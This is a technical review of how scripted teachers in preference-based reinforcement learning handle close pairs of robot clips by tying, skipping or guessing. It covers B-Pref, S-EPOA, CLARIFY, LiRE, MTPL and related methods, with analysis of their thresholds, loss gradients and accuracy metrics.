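The tie band widens as the agent improves, so a gap of 2 points that first counts as a clear preference later counts as a tie. The training procedure keeps old labels and samples from all of them whenever it updates the reward model, so the model is trained on labels made with different tie bands. For gaps of 2 points, early decisive labels push the model's predictions apart, while later tie labels pull them together.

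The share of ties depends on how much the returns vary as well as on the width of the band, so a wider band does not always produce more ties. If the spread of returns grows in proportion to their average, the share stays about the same. The share rises if the agent settles into a steady routine in which every clip earns nearly the same return.

The rule is least realistic at the start of training. An agent that has learned almost nothing has an average return near zero, which makes the threshold tiny. The teacher then ranks two clips of aimless movement even when their rewards differ by a fraction of a point, while human labelers would probably call them a tie.

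The threshold also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Suppose a programmer adds 1 point to the reward for every step. In episodes of fixed length, this doesn't change any rankings or reward gaps, and an agent would learn the same behaviour. But the average return in the example rises from 600 to 1,600, which raises the threshold from 3 to 8, so pairs with a gap of 5 points become ties.

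The rule fails when the average return is negative. Many reward functions subtract a penalty at each step, for instance for effort or distance from a target. With an average return of −600, the threshold is −3. The Equal teacher never ties, because an absolute difference cannot be negative. The Skip teacher discards every pair whose better segment earns less than −3, including a typical pair with returns of −30 and −25. It would answer only if at least one segment did about ten times better than average. A threshold based on the spread of returns would avoid both problems, because adding a constant to the reward does not change the spread.

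### Skipped failures and similar clips

Lee and colleagues introduce the skip rule to model a labeler who skips a pair when neither segment contains a desired behaviour. The formula matches that description because it depends only on the higher of the two returns. In their results section, however, they say the Skip teacher skips queries with "similar behaviors", which sounds like a rule about the difference in reward between the segments.

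If returns are never negative and both thresholds come from the same formula, the Equal teacher would tie every pair that the Skip teacher discards. The Skip teacher discards a pair when the better segment's return is below the threshold, so both returns lie between zero and the threshold and must differ by less than the threshold. But the Equal teacher also ties some pairs that the Skip teacher would label. With a threshold of 3, for example, the Equal teacher ties returns of 31 and 29, while the Skip teacher names a winner. Most pairs of similar clips from a competent agent are of this kind.

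The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In a teacher with both faults, the skip test removes the pairs of failures before the tie test runs. If the tie test ran first, it would mark all of these pairs as ties and the teacher would never skip.

This order conflicts with the instructions Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors, who were to call two fallen pendulums a tie. A B-Pref teacher with both faults skips a pair of failures if both returns are low enough. It has no rule for a pendulum that has swung out of view, because the program computes the returns directly, without anyone watching a clip. An experiment with the Skip teacher therefore shows the effect of labelers refusing to rank failures, but does not cover cases where labelers cannot see what happened.

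### Results with one fault at a time

Lee and colleagues tested the teachers with two learning algorithms. PEBBLE starts with a period of exploration without labels, so that the first queries show varied behaviour. It also stores past experience and recalculates the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. PrefPPO is a newer implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method and trains the agent only on recent experience. Both algorithms had the exploration period in the main comparison.

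The researchers used four simulated tasks. In two from the DeepMind Control Suite, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, Quadruped, learn to walk. In the other two, from Meta-world, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a target. For the walking tasks, the researchers divided the agent's true return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two agents did equally well. For the arm tasks, they measured how often the arm succeeded. They ran each combination ten times and averaged the middle half of the results to limit the influence of unusually good or bad runs.

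On Quadruped, which Lee and colleagues describe as a hard environment, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than the perfect teacher did, even though both give less information. Across the tasks, the algorithms did fairly well with these three teachers and often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. Lee and colleagues group the labels the same way. They consider labels from the first three teachers correct and note that labels from the other two can be wrong.

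Whether an accuracy figure reflects this difference depends on how it counts ties. Suppose the Equal teacher ties on 30% of its queries. The Mistake teacher always chooses and is right 90% of the time. Their scores are then:

| Rule | Equal teacher | Mistake teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Answered-only | 100% | 90% |
| All-query | 70% | 90% |
| Half-credit | 85% | 90% |
| Three-way, with the teacher's own tie band | 100% | 63% |

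All-query accuracy puts the Equal teacher behind when it ties on more than 10% of queries, and half-credit accuracy does so above 20%. Someone who chose labelers by either rule could reject the teacher whose labels are better for training. Answered-only accuracy gives the right order here only because the Equal teacher's ties are harmless. It would give the same 100% to a teacher that tied on pairs with large reward gaps, and training on those ties would distort the reward model.

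The comparison between the Skip teacher and the perfect teacher also depends on whether a skipped query counts toward the budget. On the walking tasks, PEBBLE had budgets of up to 2,000 queries, asked in sessions of 200. The paper's pseudocode draws a fixed number of pairs in each session and does not replace skipped pairs. If the experiments followed it, a Skip teacher that skipped 15% of its queries would have supplied 1,700 labels where the perfect teacher supplied 2,000, and would have achieved its advantage on Quadruped with fewer labels. But the pseudocode doesn't settle the question, because it is incomplete. It stores empty answers, for which the loss function is undefined, so working code must contain a step that the pseudocode leaves out. The documentation published with the code lists each teacher's settings but does not mention how skips affect the budget.

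### Query selection and the share of ties

The number of ties also depends on which pairs the algorithm selects. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing queries for PEBBLE on Quadruped. Uniform sampling selects pairs at random. Coverage-based sampling selects pairs that differ from one another as much as possible. Uncertainty-based sampling starts with a random batch and keeps the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is least certain.

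They measured this uncertainty by the entropy of a single model's prediction or by the disagreement among several reward models trained on the same labels. Entropy is highest when the predicted returns are equal, so if the predictions are roughly right, choosing pairs by entropy selects ones that are nearly tied.

With a budget of 2,000 queries, the Equal teacher gave more tie answers under uncertainty-based sampling than under the other methods, but the agents trained on those answers reached higher returns. Lee and colleagues attribute the higher returns to the choice of pairs, since the model learns more from queries it is unsure about. Coverage-based sampling did no better than random sampling and made selection slower.

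A high share of ties therefore does not indicate a poor labeler or wasted queries. With the same thresholds, the Equal teacher would score lower on all-query accuracy when a better selection method chose its queries. Two studies' all-query accuracies can be compared only if the studies drew their pairs in the same way. But the result does not show that ties are better than decisive answers, because the selection methods changed both which clips the teacher compared and how often it tied, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

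The main comparison of the six teachers also used disagreement-based selection, so the perfect teacher probably had to pick a winner on many close pairs that a random sample would seldom have included. Its disadvantage on Quadruped might be smaller with random queries.

### Possible reasons for the advantage of ties

Lee and colleagues did not test why the Equal and Skip teachers did better than the perfect one. One possible reason is that a decisive label doesn't show how large the gap between two clips is. The perfect teacher gives the same label, (1, 0), to a pair that differs by 0.01 points and to one that differs by 20. In both cases, the loss keeps falling as the predicted difference grows, so training pushes the predictions apart even when the clips are almost identical. A tie label pulls the predictions together, which adds some information about the size of the gap.

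This explanation fits the Equal teacher but not the Skip teacher, which adds no such labels. Both teachers, however, avoid ranking one failure above another, which the perfect teacher must do. The Equal teacher ties these pairs and the Skip teacher drops them. On a hard task, where an agent fails for a long time, rankings of failures may make up much of the early data and may reward accidental movements that have little to do with walking. If this is the main cause, it should matter little whether a labeler ties or skips these pairs, as long as the labeler doesn't have to rank them.

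A direct test would compare the Equal teacher with one that skips exactly the pairs the Equal teacher ties. If both did equally well, the Equal teacher's benefit would come from leaving out the forced choices, but worse results from the skipping teacher would show that the tie labels are useful in themselves. The B-Pref experiments have no such teacher, although later researchers have written teachers that skip or guess on close pairs.

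Ties might also help by making the reward model less confident. Lee and colleagues tried another way of doing this, label smoothing, which replaces (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05) and leaves (0.5, 0.5) unchanged. The marginal gains count slightly against this explanation, but they ran the test on the two-legged walker with the Mistake teacher, where the main problem was wrong labels.

B-Pref sets the threshold factor to 0.1 in every experiment, so the results don't show whether a band half or twice as wide would have helped more, or at what width ties begin to do harm. With a factor of 1, the Equal teacher would tie on any pair whose gap was smaller than the return of an average segment, and few decisive labels would remain.

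Lee and colleagues did not compare the thresholds with people's answers. They chose the formula, which uses the agent's average return, to make tasks with different reward scales comparable. A labeler who watches two clips cannot know that average. They acknowledge that each simulated fault on its own may not match human behaviour. People do give tie answers, as in the crowd study by Metcalf and colleagues, but the threshold of a tenth of an average segment's return is a guess.

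### Later uses of the teachers

Much of the later work with these teachers has focused on wrong labels, which did the most damage in the original experiments. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe Equal, Skip, Myopic and Mistake as four models of noisy labeling and develop their method against the Mistake teacher. They argue that a solution to a hard problem can often be adapted to easier ones. They count ties and skips as noise, whereas Lee and colleagues counted them as correct labels.

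RIME compares each label with the reward model's prediction using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the label and the predicted probabilities match and grows as they differ. Labels whose divergence is below a lower limit count as trustworthy. RIME leaves out labels between the lower limit and an upper one, and reverses those above the upper limit before using them, assuming the teacher made a mistake. The lower limit starts high and falls during training, because early predictions are unreliable and a low limit would remove many good labels.

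The argument from hard to easy problems does not fully apply to ties. Suppose the model gives the first segment a 99% chance of winning. The divergence is 0.01 for the label "first", 4.6 for "second" and 1.6 for "equal". When the prediction is this one-sided, a tie has a much lower divergence than a reversed answer, so it can more easily stay below the lower limit. If a tie did exceed the upper limit, reversing it would turn (0.5, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.5), and a label treated as wrong would return to the training data unchanged. Correcting mistaken ties would require a different repair, such as replacing them with the model's predicted preference.

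*To Go Far, Go Together*, from August 2026, switches on all five faults for every query. The study trains simulated robots to suit up to 100 artificial users, each of whom prefers a certain speed and, in some tasks, a certain energy use or height. A known function gives each user's satisfaction with every step on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher first applies a discount factor of 0.9 to the steps of each 25-step segment, which gives the last ten steps 70% of the weight. It then uses these weighted returns in every later step:

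- It skips the query if the better return is below 0.1 times the user's mean segment return.
- It answers "equal" if the gap is below 0.1 times the same mean.
- Otherwise it makes a noisy choice with $\beta = 12$.
- Finally, it reverses 10% of its decisive answers.

The mean comes from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour instead of the agent's current performance, so a given user's threshold is the same for every query. Satisfaction is never negative, so the thresholds cannot fall below zero. This version also applies short-sightedness before the skip and tie tests, so every outcome is based on the same returns. Because the skip and tie thresholds are equal, every skipped pair would again have been a tie if the tie test had come first.

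Unlike the thresholds, the noise setting is the same for every user. For a user whose mean segment return is 3, the tie band ends at a gap of 0.3, where the teacher's noisy choice is right 97% of the time, or 88% after the random reversals. For a user with unusual tastes, whose mean is only 0.5, the band ends at 0.05. Just outside it, the teacher is right 65% of the time before the reversals and 62% after them. The second user's labels therefore include many near-guesses on pairs whose gap would count as a tie for the first user. In a study of people whom training tends to serve badly, this could add to the disadvantage of users with rare preferences.

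The combined faults did little harm on average. The paper's main method, CurriPO, trained agents for 12 or 100 users on four tasks. Average satisfaction was higher with the faulty teacher than with the perfect one in four of the eight comparisons. The largest change was a drop from 0.51 to 0.39, with 12 users who cared only about speed. But the researchers trained each reward model until it agreed with the perfect teacher on at least 90% of held-out pairs. This is a weak test of the labels themselves, because that training had to remove most of the damage from bad labels before the agents began to learn.

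That 90% was measured against the study's perfect teacher, which names a winner for every held-out pair, including pairs that the faulty teacher would have tied or skipped. A reward model that had learned from tie labels to predict nearly equal returns would still have to rank those returns correctly to score well. The paper also doesn't report what share of queries were skipped or tied, and because all five faults were active at once, its results cannot show what ties or skips contributed.

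## Scripted teachers that guess, skip or answer "equal" on close pairs

The Equal teacher in B-Pref answers "equal" on every close pair, and Lee and colleagues did not test other answers to the same pairs. Later papers share the premise that people struggle to compare segments with a small reward gap, but their teachers handle such pairs in different ways. In *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024), the teacher picks a segment at random. In *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, it skips the pair. In two other papers, it answers "equal". *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) uses these answers to rank segments, and *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives them a separate loss function.

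### Four rules for a close pair

S-EPOA trains an agent while it collects labels. Its teacher decides whether a pair is close by comparing the whole episodes from which the two segments come. If $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ are the episodes, it picks at random when

$$|R(\tau_0) - R(\tau_1)| < \epsilon \, R_{\text{avg}},$$

where $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the average return of the ten most recent episodes. Otherwise it prefers the segment with the higher return. The researchers call $\epsilon$ the error rate and set it to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They always draw the two segments from different episodes, because two clips from one episode would count as close every time.

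Mu, Luan and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that people judge a policy by its overall effectiveness. But a labeler who watches two 1.5-second clips does not see the rest of the episodes. Suppose the average return is 600 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, so the threshold is 60. If one episode earns 600 and the other 620, the teacher picks at random, even when one clip shows the robot running and the other shows it on its back. If the episodes earn 600 and 300, the teacher ranks the clips correctly even when they look identical.

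CLARIFY is an offline method, which means that it learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. Its teacher compares the segments themselves and skips when

$$|R(\sigma_0) - R(\sigma_1)| < \epsilon \, H \, r_{\text{avg}}.$$

The segment length $H$ is 50 steps, and $r_{\text{avg}}$ is the average true reward per step in the dataset. Mu, Hu and colleagues call $\epsilon$ the skip rate and use 0.5 and 0.7, so two segments count as close if their returns differ by less than 50% or 70%, respectively, of an average segment's return.

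The CLARIFY paper describes its teacher's rule as similar to the "threshold" mechanism in LiRE, a method by Choi and colleagues. Both teachers check for a small gap, but they label such pairs differently. LiRE's teacher labels a pair 0.5, a tie, if the returns of its 25-step segments differ by less than 12.5 points. CLARIFY's teacher leaves close pairs out of reward learning, as an appendix to the paper explains.

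Multi-Type Preference Learning, or MTPL, uses B-Pref's Equal teacher with its original threshold, a tenth of an average segment's return.

The constants are easier to compare per step. In the robot-arm tasks from Meta-world, the reward for a step ranges from 0 to 10. If the average is 5, the rules draw the line here:

| Teacher | What it compares | Largest close gap, per step | Answer on a close pair |
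|---|---|---|---|
| S-EPOA | Whole episodes | 0.5, 1 or 1.5 | Random choice |
| CLARIFY | Segments | 2.5 or 3.5 | Skip |
| LiRE | Segments | 0.5 | Tie |
| MTPL | Segments | 0.5 | Tie |

Choi and colleagues chose 12.5 for LiRE because B-Pref's formula gives that number for a medium-quality policy that earns 5 per step. CLARIFY's narrower band is five times as wide as LiRE's, so comparing their results would mix the effect of the teacher's answer on close pairs with the effect of the band's width. None of these formulas comes from human answers. *DAPPER* set its thresholds for automatic labels at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 after measuring when people could tell two behaviours apart, but its scale measures the difference between policies rather than a reward gap.

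### The pull of each answer on the reward model

Let $d$ be the reward model's predicted return for the first segment minus its prediction for the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first segment wins with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$. If the label puts weight $\mu$ on the first segment, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial d} = p - \mu.$$

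Training lowers $d$ when this gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative. For a tie, $\mu$ is one half and the gradient is $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which has the same sign as $d$, so the tie pulls $d$ toward zero from either side. A fair coin flip gives $p - 1$ or $p$ with equal probability. Its average is also $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$. A skip has no gradient at all. At $d = 1$, where $p$ is 0.73, the numbers are:

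| Answer | Gradient | Average gradient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Random choice | −0.27 or 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| Skip | none | 0 | 0 |

A single tie answer exerts the same pull as a coin flip does on average, but without the noise. The two possible gradients of a coin flip always differ by 1, so their standard deviation is 0.5 whatever the model predicts. Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise, but more pairs are needed when the predicted difference $d$ is small, because the pull is weaker. At $d = 1$, the average pull reaches twice its standard deviation after about 19 randomly labeled pairs. At $d = 0.2$, this takes about 400 pairs, a large part of the label budget in most of these experiments.

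The equality also holds only on average over possible labels. The training program stores the result of the teacher's coin flip, so the model trains on the same arbitrary winner in every pass through the data. A large enough network can memorize that winner, which pushes $d$ away from zero.

Statisticians who rank competitors have similar options. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three standard treatments of a tied match: "add" gives both sides a win, "spread" gives each half a win, and "forget" ignores the match. "Spread" corresponds to a tie label, and "forget" corresponds to a skip. "Add" is like storing the labels (1, 0) and (0, 1) together. Their combined gradient is $2p - 1$, twice that of one tie label.

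These treatments also change the scale of the loss. Even a reward model that predicts every tie perfectly has a loss of log 2 (about 0.693) on the tied pairs. Suppose a model's average loss on decisive answers is 0.2. If the teacher skips the close pairs, the reported loss is also 0.2. If the teacher instead ties on 30% of all pairs and the model predicts those ties perfectly, the reported loss is 0.35, even though the model's predictions for the decisive pairs haven't changed. If the teacher guesses, the network can memorize the random labels and reach a training loss near zero, but its average loss on new random labels cannot fall below 0.693. Researchers should therefore compare losses on the decisive pairs alone, or subtract the unavoidable part, as the divergence in RIME does.

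### Flattened differences and missing comparisons

The teacher labels two segments "equal" when their returns differ by less than the threshold, so most ties in these experiments are between segments with slightly different returns. Each of these labels contains a small error, always toward equality.

Suppose a teacher with a tie band of 3 compares three segments with returns of 10, 12 and 14. It calls the first and second equal, and the second and third equal, but prefers the third to the first. If the reward model can assign any return to each segment, the loss is smallest when the predicted returns of neighbouring segments are about 0.76 apart and those of the outer two are about 1.5 apart. The preference for the third segment over the first widens both gaps between neighbours, so the model learns the right order even for the two pairs that the teacher called equal. The ties only limit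 how far apart the predictions move. If all three returns had been within 3 points of one another, the teacher would have called every pair equal, the loss would be smallest with three identical predictions, and the model would not learn the real differences.

If the teacher skips the two close pairs, the only remaining label prefers the third segment to the first. Training on that label keeps pushing their predicted returns apart. No label includes the middle segment, so its predicted return depends on what the network has learned from other pairs. It may fall between the other two if the network generalizes well, but these labels would not correct it if it didn't.

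Which error matters more probably depends on where the close pairs fall on the return scale. Two failed attempts may differ in return for reasons unrelated to the task, and labelling them "equal" then does little harm. Near the top of the scale, the same label trains the model to assign equal reward to good and slightly better behaviour, which removes the agent's incentive to improve. Skipping avoids this error, but the model's estimate of the difference then depends on easier pairs.

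Some models handle ties by giving them their own probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two, named after Rao and Kupper and after Davidson, for a method that trains language models directly on comparisons. In both, a tie is most likely when the reward difference is small, and a parameter $\nu$ controls how common ties are. In the Rao-Kupper version, the first item wins with probability

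$$\frac{1}{1 + \nu e^{-d}},$$

so a win is more likely than not only if $d$ exceeds $\log \nu$. At $\nu = 1$, ties have zero probability and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. At $\nu = 5$, two equal items tie two times out of three.

*Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for generated video with a tie parameter of 5. It reports that the plain Bradley-Terry model often assigns sizeable reward differences to pairs that people called tied, while the version with ties keeps those differences near zero and preserves large ones for clear wins. The plain model learns only from strict preferences, as if the labelers had skipped every tie, so the finding is consistent with the bias described above. However, these ties are human judgements, and there is no true reward for checking whether the differences were really small. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* also gave ties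 their own probability but had no human-annotated ties to test on.

### Random labels and query selection in S-EPOA

The way an algorithm selects queries determines how often the teacher has to guess. Mu, Luan and colleagues offer a proposition to explain why selecting queries by disagreement among reward models favours close pairs. Assume that each model's estimate of a segment's return is the true return plus an independent, normally distributed error, with the same standard deviation $c$ for every segment. For a pair with a true difference of $\Delta$, the variance of the predicted win probability across the models is approximately

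$$m(1 - m)\left(1 - \frac{1}{t}\right), \qquad m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/t}}, \qquad t = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi c^2}{4}}.$$

The variance is largest when $\Delta = 0$ and falls steadily as the true difference grows. With $c = 1$, it is 0.063 for equal segments, 0.038 for a difference of 2 and 0.006 for a difference of 5. The models disagree on close pairs because a small error in either estimate can change the predicted winner. When the difference is large, they all pick the same segment.

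The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for nearly identical clips. A neural network that overestimates one will probably overestimate the other by a similar amount, so the errors cancel in the difference. The models could then all predict that such a pair is even, so the most similar pairs need not have the highest variance. Predictions may also vary most between models for unfamiliar behaviour, a possibility the proposition excludes by giving every segment the same error.

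The data nevertheless fit its general prediction. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, Mu, Luan and colleagues found that their teacher could distinguish only 24% to 36% of the queries selected by disagreement on four locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The teacher guessed on the rest. Since half the guesses are right on average, 62% to 68% of the labels agreed with the true returns. An "error rate" of 0.3 can thus produce 38% wrong labels, compared with 10% from B-Pref's Mistake teacher.

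On the task with the lowest share, in which a two-legged robot learns to run, the teacher could distinguish 24.5% of the queries. If it had skipped or tied the other queries instead of guessing, it would have had very different scores:

| Answer on close pairs | Answered-only | All-query | Half-credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Skip or tie | 100% | 24% | 62% |

Half-credit accuracy gives guessing, skipping and answering "equal" the same score, but each would give a reward model different labels. If the teacher skips close pairs, the model would receive only correct labels, on a quarter of the queries. If the teacher answers "equal", the model would receive those same labels plus others that push it to rate the two options in each remaining pair equally. If the teacher guesses, the model would receive the same correct labels mixed with random ones for the remaining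 pairs.

S-EPOA is designed to avoid close pairs. Before any labels are collected, the agent practises a range of distinct behaviours, called skills. The algorithm then favours pairs from skills with different estimated returns, where the reward models also disagree about the pair. This raised the share of distinguishable queries on all four tasks, with an increase from 24% to 46% for the running two-legged robot but only from 25% to 29% for the running four-legged one. Agents trained with S-EPOA reached higher returns than those trained with competing methods on most tasks.

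Better labels explain only part of S-EPOA's advantage. On the running four-legged robot, S-EPOA also learned faster than the other methods with $\epsilon = 0$, when the teacher had no close pairs to guess on. The early practice alone improved the results under both ways of selecting queries. The experiments show that S-EPOA works with a guessing teacher, but they do not compare that teacher with one that skips the same pairs or labels them equal.

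### Skipped pairs in the CLARIFY experiments

CLARIFY also looks for clearer pairs. It learns to represent each segment as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that segments are far apart if the teacher can distinguish them and close together if the teacher skips. It then selects new queries at distances where clear answers have been common. Mu, Hu and colleagues compared it with five other methods on seven Meta-world tasks and two locomotion tasks. The three most relevant here are MR, a plain reward network; OPRL, which selects queries by disagreement; and LiRE, which builds ranked lists.

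The skip setting of 0.5 does not mean that the teacher skips half the queries. The share that it could answer at that setting depended on the task and on the method that chose the pairs:

| Task | OPRL | MR | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 12.67% | 50.33% | 62.67% |
| Walker-walk | 15.64% | 36.28% | 46.86% |
| Sweep-into | 25.60% | 36.67% | 68.67% |
| Dial-turn | 31.67% | 46.95% | 76.33% |

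The published algorithm counts skipped queries toward the budget, which was 1,000 for the Meta-world tasks. On the hammer task, OPRL would therefore have received about 127 usable labels and CLARIFY about 627. On each task, the teacher answered a smaller share of queries from OPRL than from any other method, as the S-EPOA proposition would predict for a method that selects queries by disagreement.

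CLARIFY achieved the best average result on all nine tasks at a setting of 0.5 and on eight at 0.7. The wider skip band at 0.7 had no consistent effect on CLARIFY's success rate, which fell from 29% to 18% on box-close, stayed at 95% on handle-pull-side and rose slightly on dial-turn. OPRL's results fell on five tasks and rose on four, with the largest drop on drawer-open, from 73% to 47%.

The paper states that skipping degrades MR's performance, but its main table can't establish this because it has no results without skipping for MR or the other preference-based methods. The only reference row is for an agent trained on the true reward, which differs from the others in much more than skips. The researchers also used higher-quality recordings than LiRE's on three of the tasks, to prevent every method from failing under the skipping teacher. They evidently found skipping harmful in preliminary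 work, but the published figures don't show how harmful it was.

The closest available comparison is with the earlier LiRE paper. Both papers used 1,000 queries and the same quality setting for the recorded data on two of the tasks. The success rates were:

| Task and study | True reward | MR | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial-turn, Choi and colleagues (ties) | 75% | 59% | 77% |
| Dial-turn, Mu, Hu and colleagues (skips, 0.5) | 77% | 14% | 46% |
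| Drawer-open, Choi and colleagues (ties) | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Drawer-open, Mu, Hu and colleagues (skips, 0.5) | 99% | 50% | 63% |

The agents trained on the true reward did about equally well in both studies, so the recorded data and the final training stage seem comparable. Both preference-based methods did much worse with the skipping teacher. But the studies also differ in the width of the band, the length of the segments and the training of the reward model. That training can make a large difference. When Choi and colleagues trained MR for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300, its success rate on another task rose from 10% to 33%. LiRE was at a further disadvantage in the CLARIFY study because it places each segment in a ranked list by a series of comparisons, and a skip doesn't show which way to continue.

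A higher answered share did not guarantee a better agent. On the hammer task, MR received answers to 50% of its queries and succeeded in 0.1% of attempts, while OPRL received answers to 13% and succeeded in 15%. OPRL also did better than MR on the other three tasks in the table of answered shares, with fewer labels each time. This agrees with B-Pref's finding that uncertainty-based selection produced more ties but better agents. Mu, Hu and colleagues tested a version of CLARIFY that always chose the pairs most likely to be clear. Its success rate was 61% on dial-turn and 49% on sweep-into, compared with 78% and 68% for the standard version. They suggest that the clearest pairs were too similar to teach the model enough.

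The "MR" column in the paper's table on the number of queries is probably mislabeled. At 1,000 queries, it lists success rates of 57.33% on dial-turn and 61.00% on sweep-into. These match OPRL's figures in the main table, where MR has 14.46% and 23.25%.

CLARIFY doesn't train its reward model on skipped pairs, but it does use them to train its embeddings, where it in effect treats a skip as a tie. Adding the loss that uses skips to the one that uses only decisive answers raised success from 71% to 78% on dial-turn and from 62% to 68% on sweep-into, with standard deviations of 3 to 9 points between runs. Treating skips as ties is reasonable for this teacher, which skips only when two returns are close. But a person may skip because the camera missed something important, and the same loss would then pull together the embeddings of two very different segments.

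### Equal answers in LiRE and MTPL

LiRE uses ties to build its ranked lists. The algorithm places each new segment by binary search, comparing it with segments already in the list. If the teacher answers "equal", the new segment joins the group of the segment it was compared with, and the search ends. The finished list gives a label for every pair of its segments, a tie within a group and a preference between groups. With 100 answers per list, Choi and colleagues obtained about 47 segments in nine groups, and each answer produced about 11 training pairs.

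The method assumes that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. A teacher with a tie band breaks this rule even when it makes no mistakes. Segments with returns of 100, 110 and 120 can all enter one group if the algorithm compares 110 with 100 and then 120 with 110, since each gap is below 12.5. The list then labels 100 and 120 as equal, although the teacher would have preferred 120 if asked directly. One tie answer can therefore create several labels that are less accurate than the answer.

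LiRE also computes the win probability differently, dividing the first segment's predicted return by the sum of both segments' predicted returns. This equals the logistic function of the difference between their logarithms, so the gradients derived above still apply, with $d$ as the logarithm of the ratio of the two returns. A tie pulls this ratio toward 1.

With 500 answers, LiRE succeeded in 75% of attempts on average across eight Meta-world tasks, compared with 40% for MR. Adding only the ranked lists to MR raised its average to 46%, and adding only the new formula raised it to 54%. Both methods had the same teacher, which gave ties, so LiRE's gain over MR does not measure the value of ties.

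In an experiment with different thresholds, a smaller threshold, which produces fewer ties, improved LiRE's results. At 25 points, twice the standard setting, LiRE's advantage over MR with the new formula disappeared on a button-pressing task. With a threshold that wide, the lists contain fewer groups, so they hold less information about order. B-Pref found a tie-giving teacher better than a perfect one on its hardest task, but LiRE's result suggests that ties are a poor substitute for correct decisive answers when the teacher can supply them. The threshold experiment did not test skips.

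MTPL replaces the cross-entropy loss for ties with a squared error,

$$\text{loss}_{\text{equal}} = \left[\hat R(\sigma_0) - \hat R(\sigma_1)\right]^2,$$

averages it over all tied pairs, multiplies it by a weight of usually 0.05, and adds it to the average cross-entropy of the decisive answers. Unlike the cross-entropy of a tie, this loss is zero when the two predictions match. Liu and colleagues added it to four existing methods and tested each on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five runs per combination. The average return was higher with MTPL in all 40 combinations. The paper reports an average improvement of 27.34% over eight of the tasks, and the median of the 32 improvements in its table is about 17%.

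It reports the other two tasks separately because their percentages are extreme. On Point_mass_easy, in which the agent steers a ball to a target, the average gain was 40,490%. PEBBLE's return there rose from 1.25 to 677, a real change from failure to frequent success. On Hopper_hop the average gain was 3,188%, mainly because returns started near zero. PEBBLE's return rose only from 0.17 to 20, while an agent trained on the true reward reached 254.

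The meaning of the results depends on how the original methods handled ties, which the paper leaves unclear. It says that earlier methods largely ignored equal answers. If those methods discarded equal answers, the comparison is between using ties as labels and skipping them, and the gains are evidence that ties contain useful information. On Point_mass_easy, fewer than 5% of answers were decisive, so a method that discarded ties would have kept fewer than 20 of 400 labels.

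But all four methods use cross-entropy, which also accepts the label (0.5, 0.5). If they trained on ties in that form, MTPL's advantage would have a nearly opposite explanation, that it prevents ties from outweighing the decisive answers. For a small predicted difference $d$, the cross-entropy of a tie is approximately $\log 2 + d^2/8$, so an ordinary tie label behaves like a squared error with a weight of 0.125. With equal numbers of ties and decisive answers, MTPL's weight of 0.05 pulls predicted differences below about 5 toward zero less strongly than the ordinary label does. And because MTPL averages ties and decisive answers separately, a few decisive labels keep their full influence however many ties there are.

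The paper's further experiments suggest that ties help, but they don't settle this question. Improvements were larger on tasks with more ties, and on a pendulum task they grew when the researchers widened the tie band. Learning from ties alone worked less well than learning from decisive answers alone, which is expected because a reward model that gives every segment the same return satisfies all ties. Using both worked best, though results declined slightly when the weight on ties rose to 1.

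### A test that changes only the treatment of ties

*RENEW* (2026) isolates the choice between skipping and tying, although it trains a different kind of model, a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. It improves the model by comparing two predicted sequences and preferring the one closer to what really happened. The standard version leaves out pairs in which both sequences have exactly the same error. A separate experiment includes these pairs with a label of 0.5 and changes nothing else.

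They did this for RENEW and a simpler baseline in three simulated puzzle environments, with 10,000 labels and five runs each. The effect was small and inconsistent. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, including ties reduced the baseline's final prediction error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised RENEW's from 0.078 to 0.085. In a sliding puzzle, RENEW's error fell from 1.32 to 1.27 and the baseline's error hardly changed. Most differences were within the 95% confidence intervals, and the intervals overlapped even for the baseline's improvement in Sokoban.

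All of these ties are exact, so labeling them 0.5 never hides a real difference. In the robot experiments, nearly all ties come from a threshold that labels segments "equal" although their returns differ. RENEW's result therefore doesn't show whether ties or skips work better for pairs that are merely close.

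## Human and machine labelers tested on pairs with known reward gaps

The S-EPOA and CLARIFY papers also tested the premise behind their scripted teachers on people. On pairs with known reward gaps, the labelers agreed with the reward less often when the gap was small. But the tests were small, and the labelers were the papers' own authors. Both papers then compared query selection methods by how accurately people labeled the queries, and that accuracy depends on which pairs each method chose.

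### Human answers at fixed reward gaps

For S-EPOA, Mu, Luan and colleagues labeled 60 queries at each of several reward gaps. Each query showed two clips of a simulated robot, 1.5 seconds or 50 steps long. The share of answers that matched the known reward fell as the gap shrank.

These labelers probably could not skip. Their instructions were to select the better segment, with no mention of a third option, and the stored labels allow only (1, 0) or (0, 1). The instructions also included tie-breakers. For a two-legged robot learning to run, the labeler first checked which robot was upright, then which moved faster, then which covered more distance. If nobody skipped, the match rate does not depend on how skips are scored.

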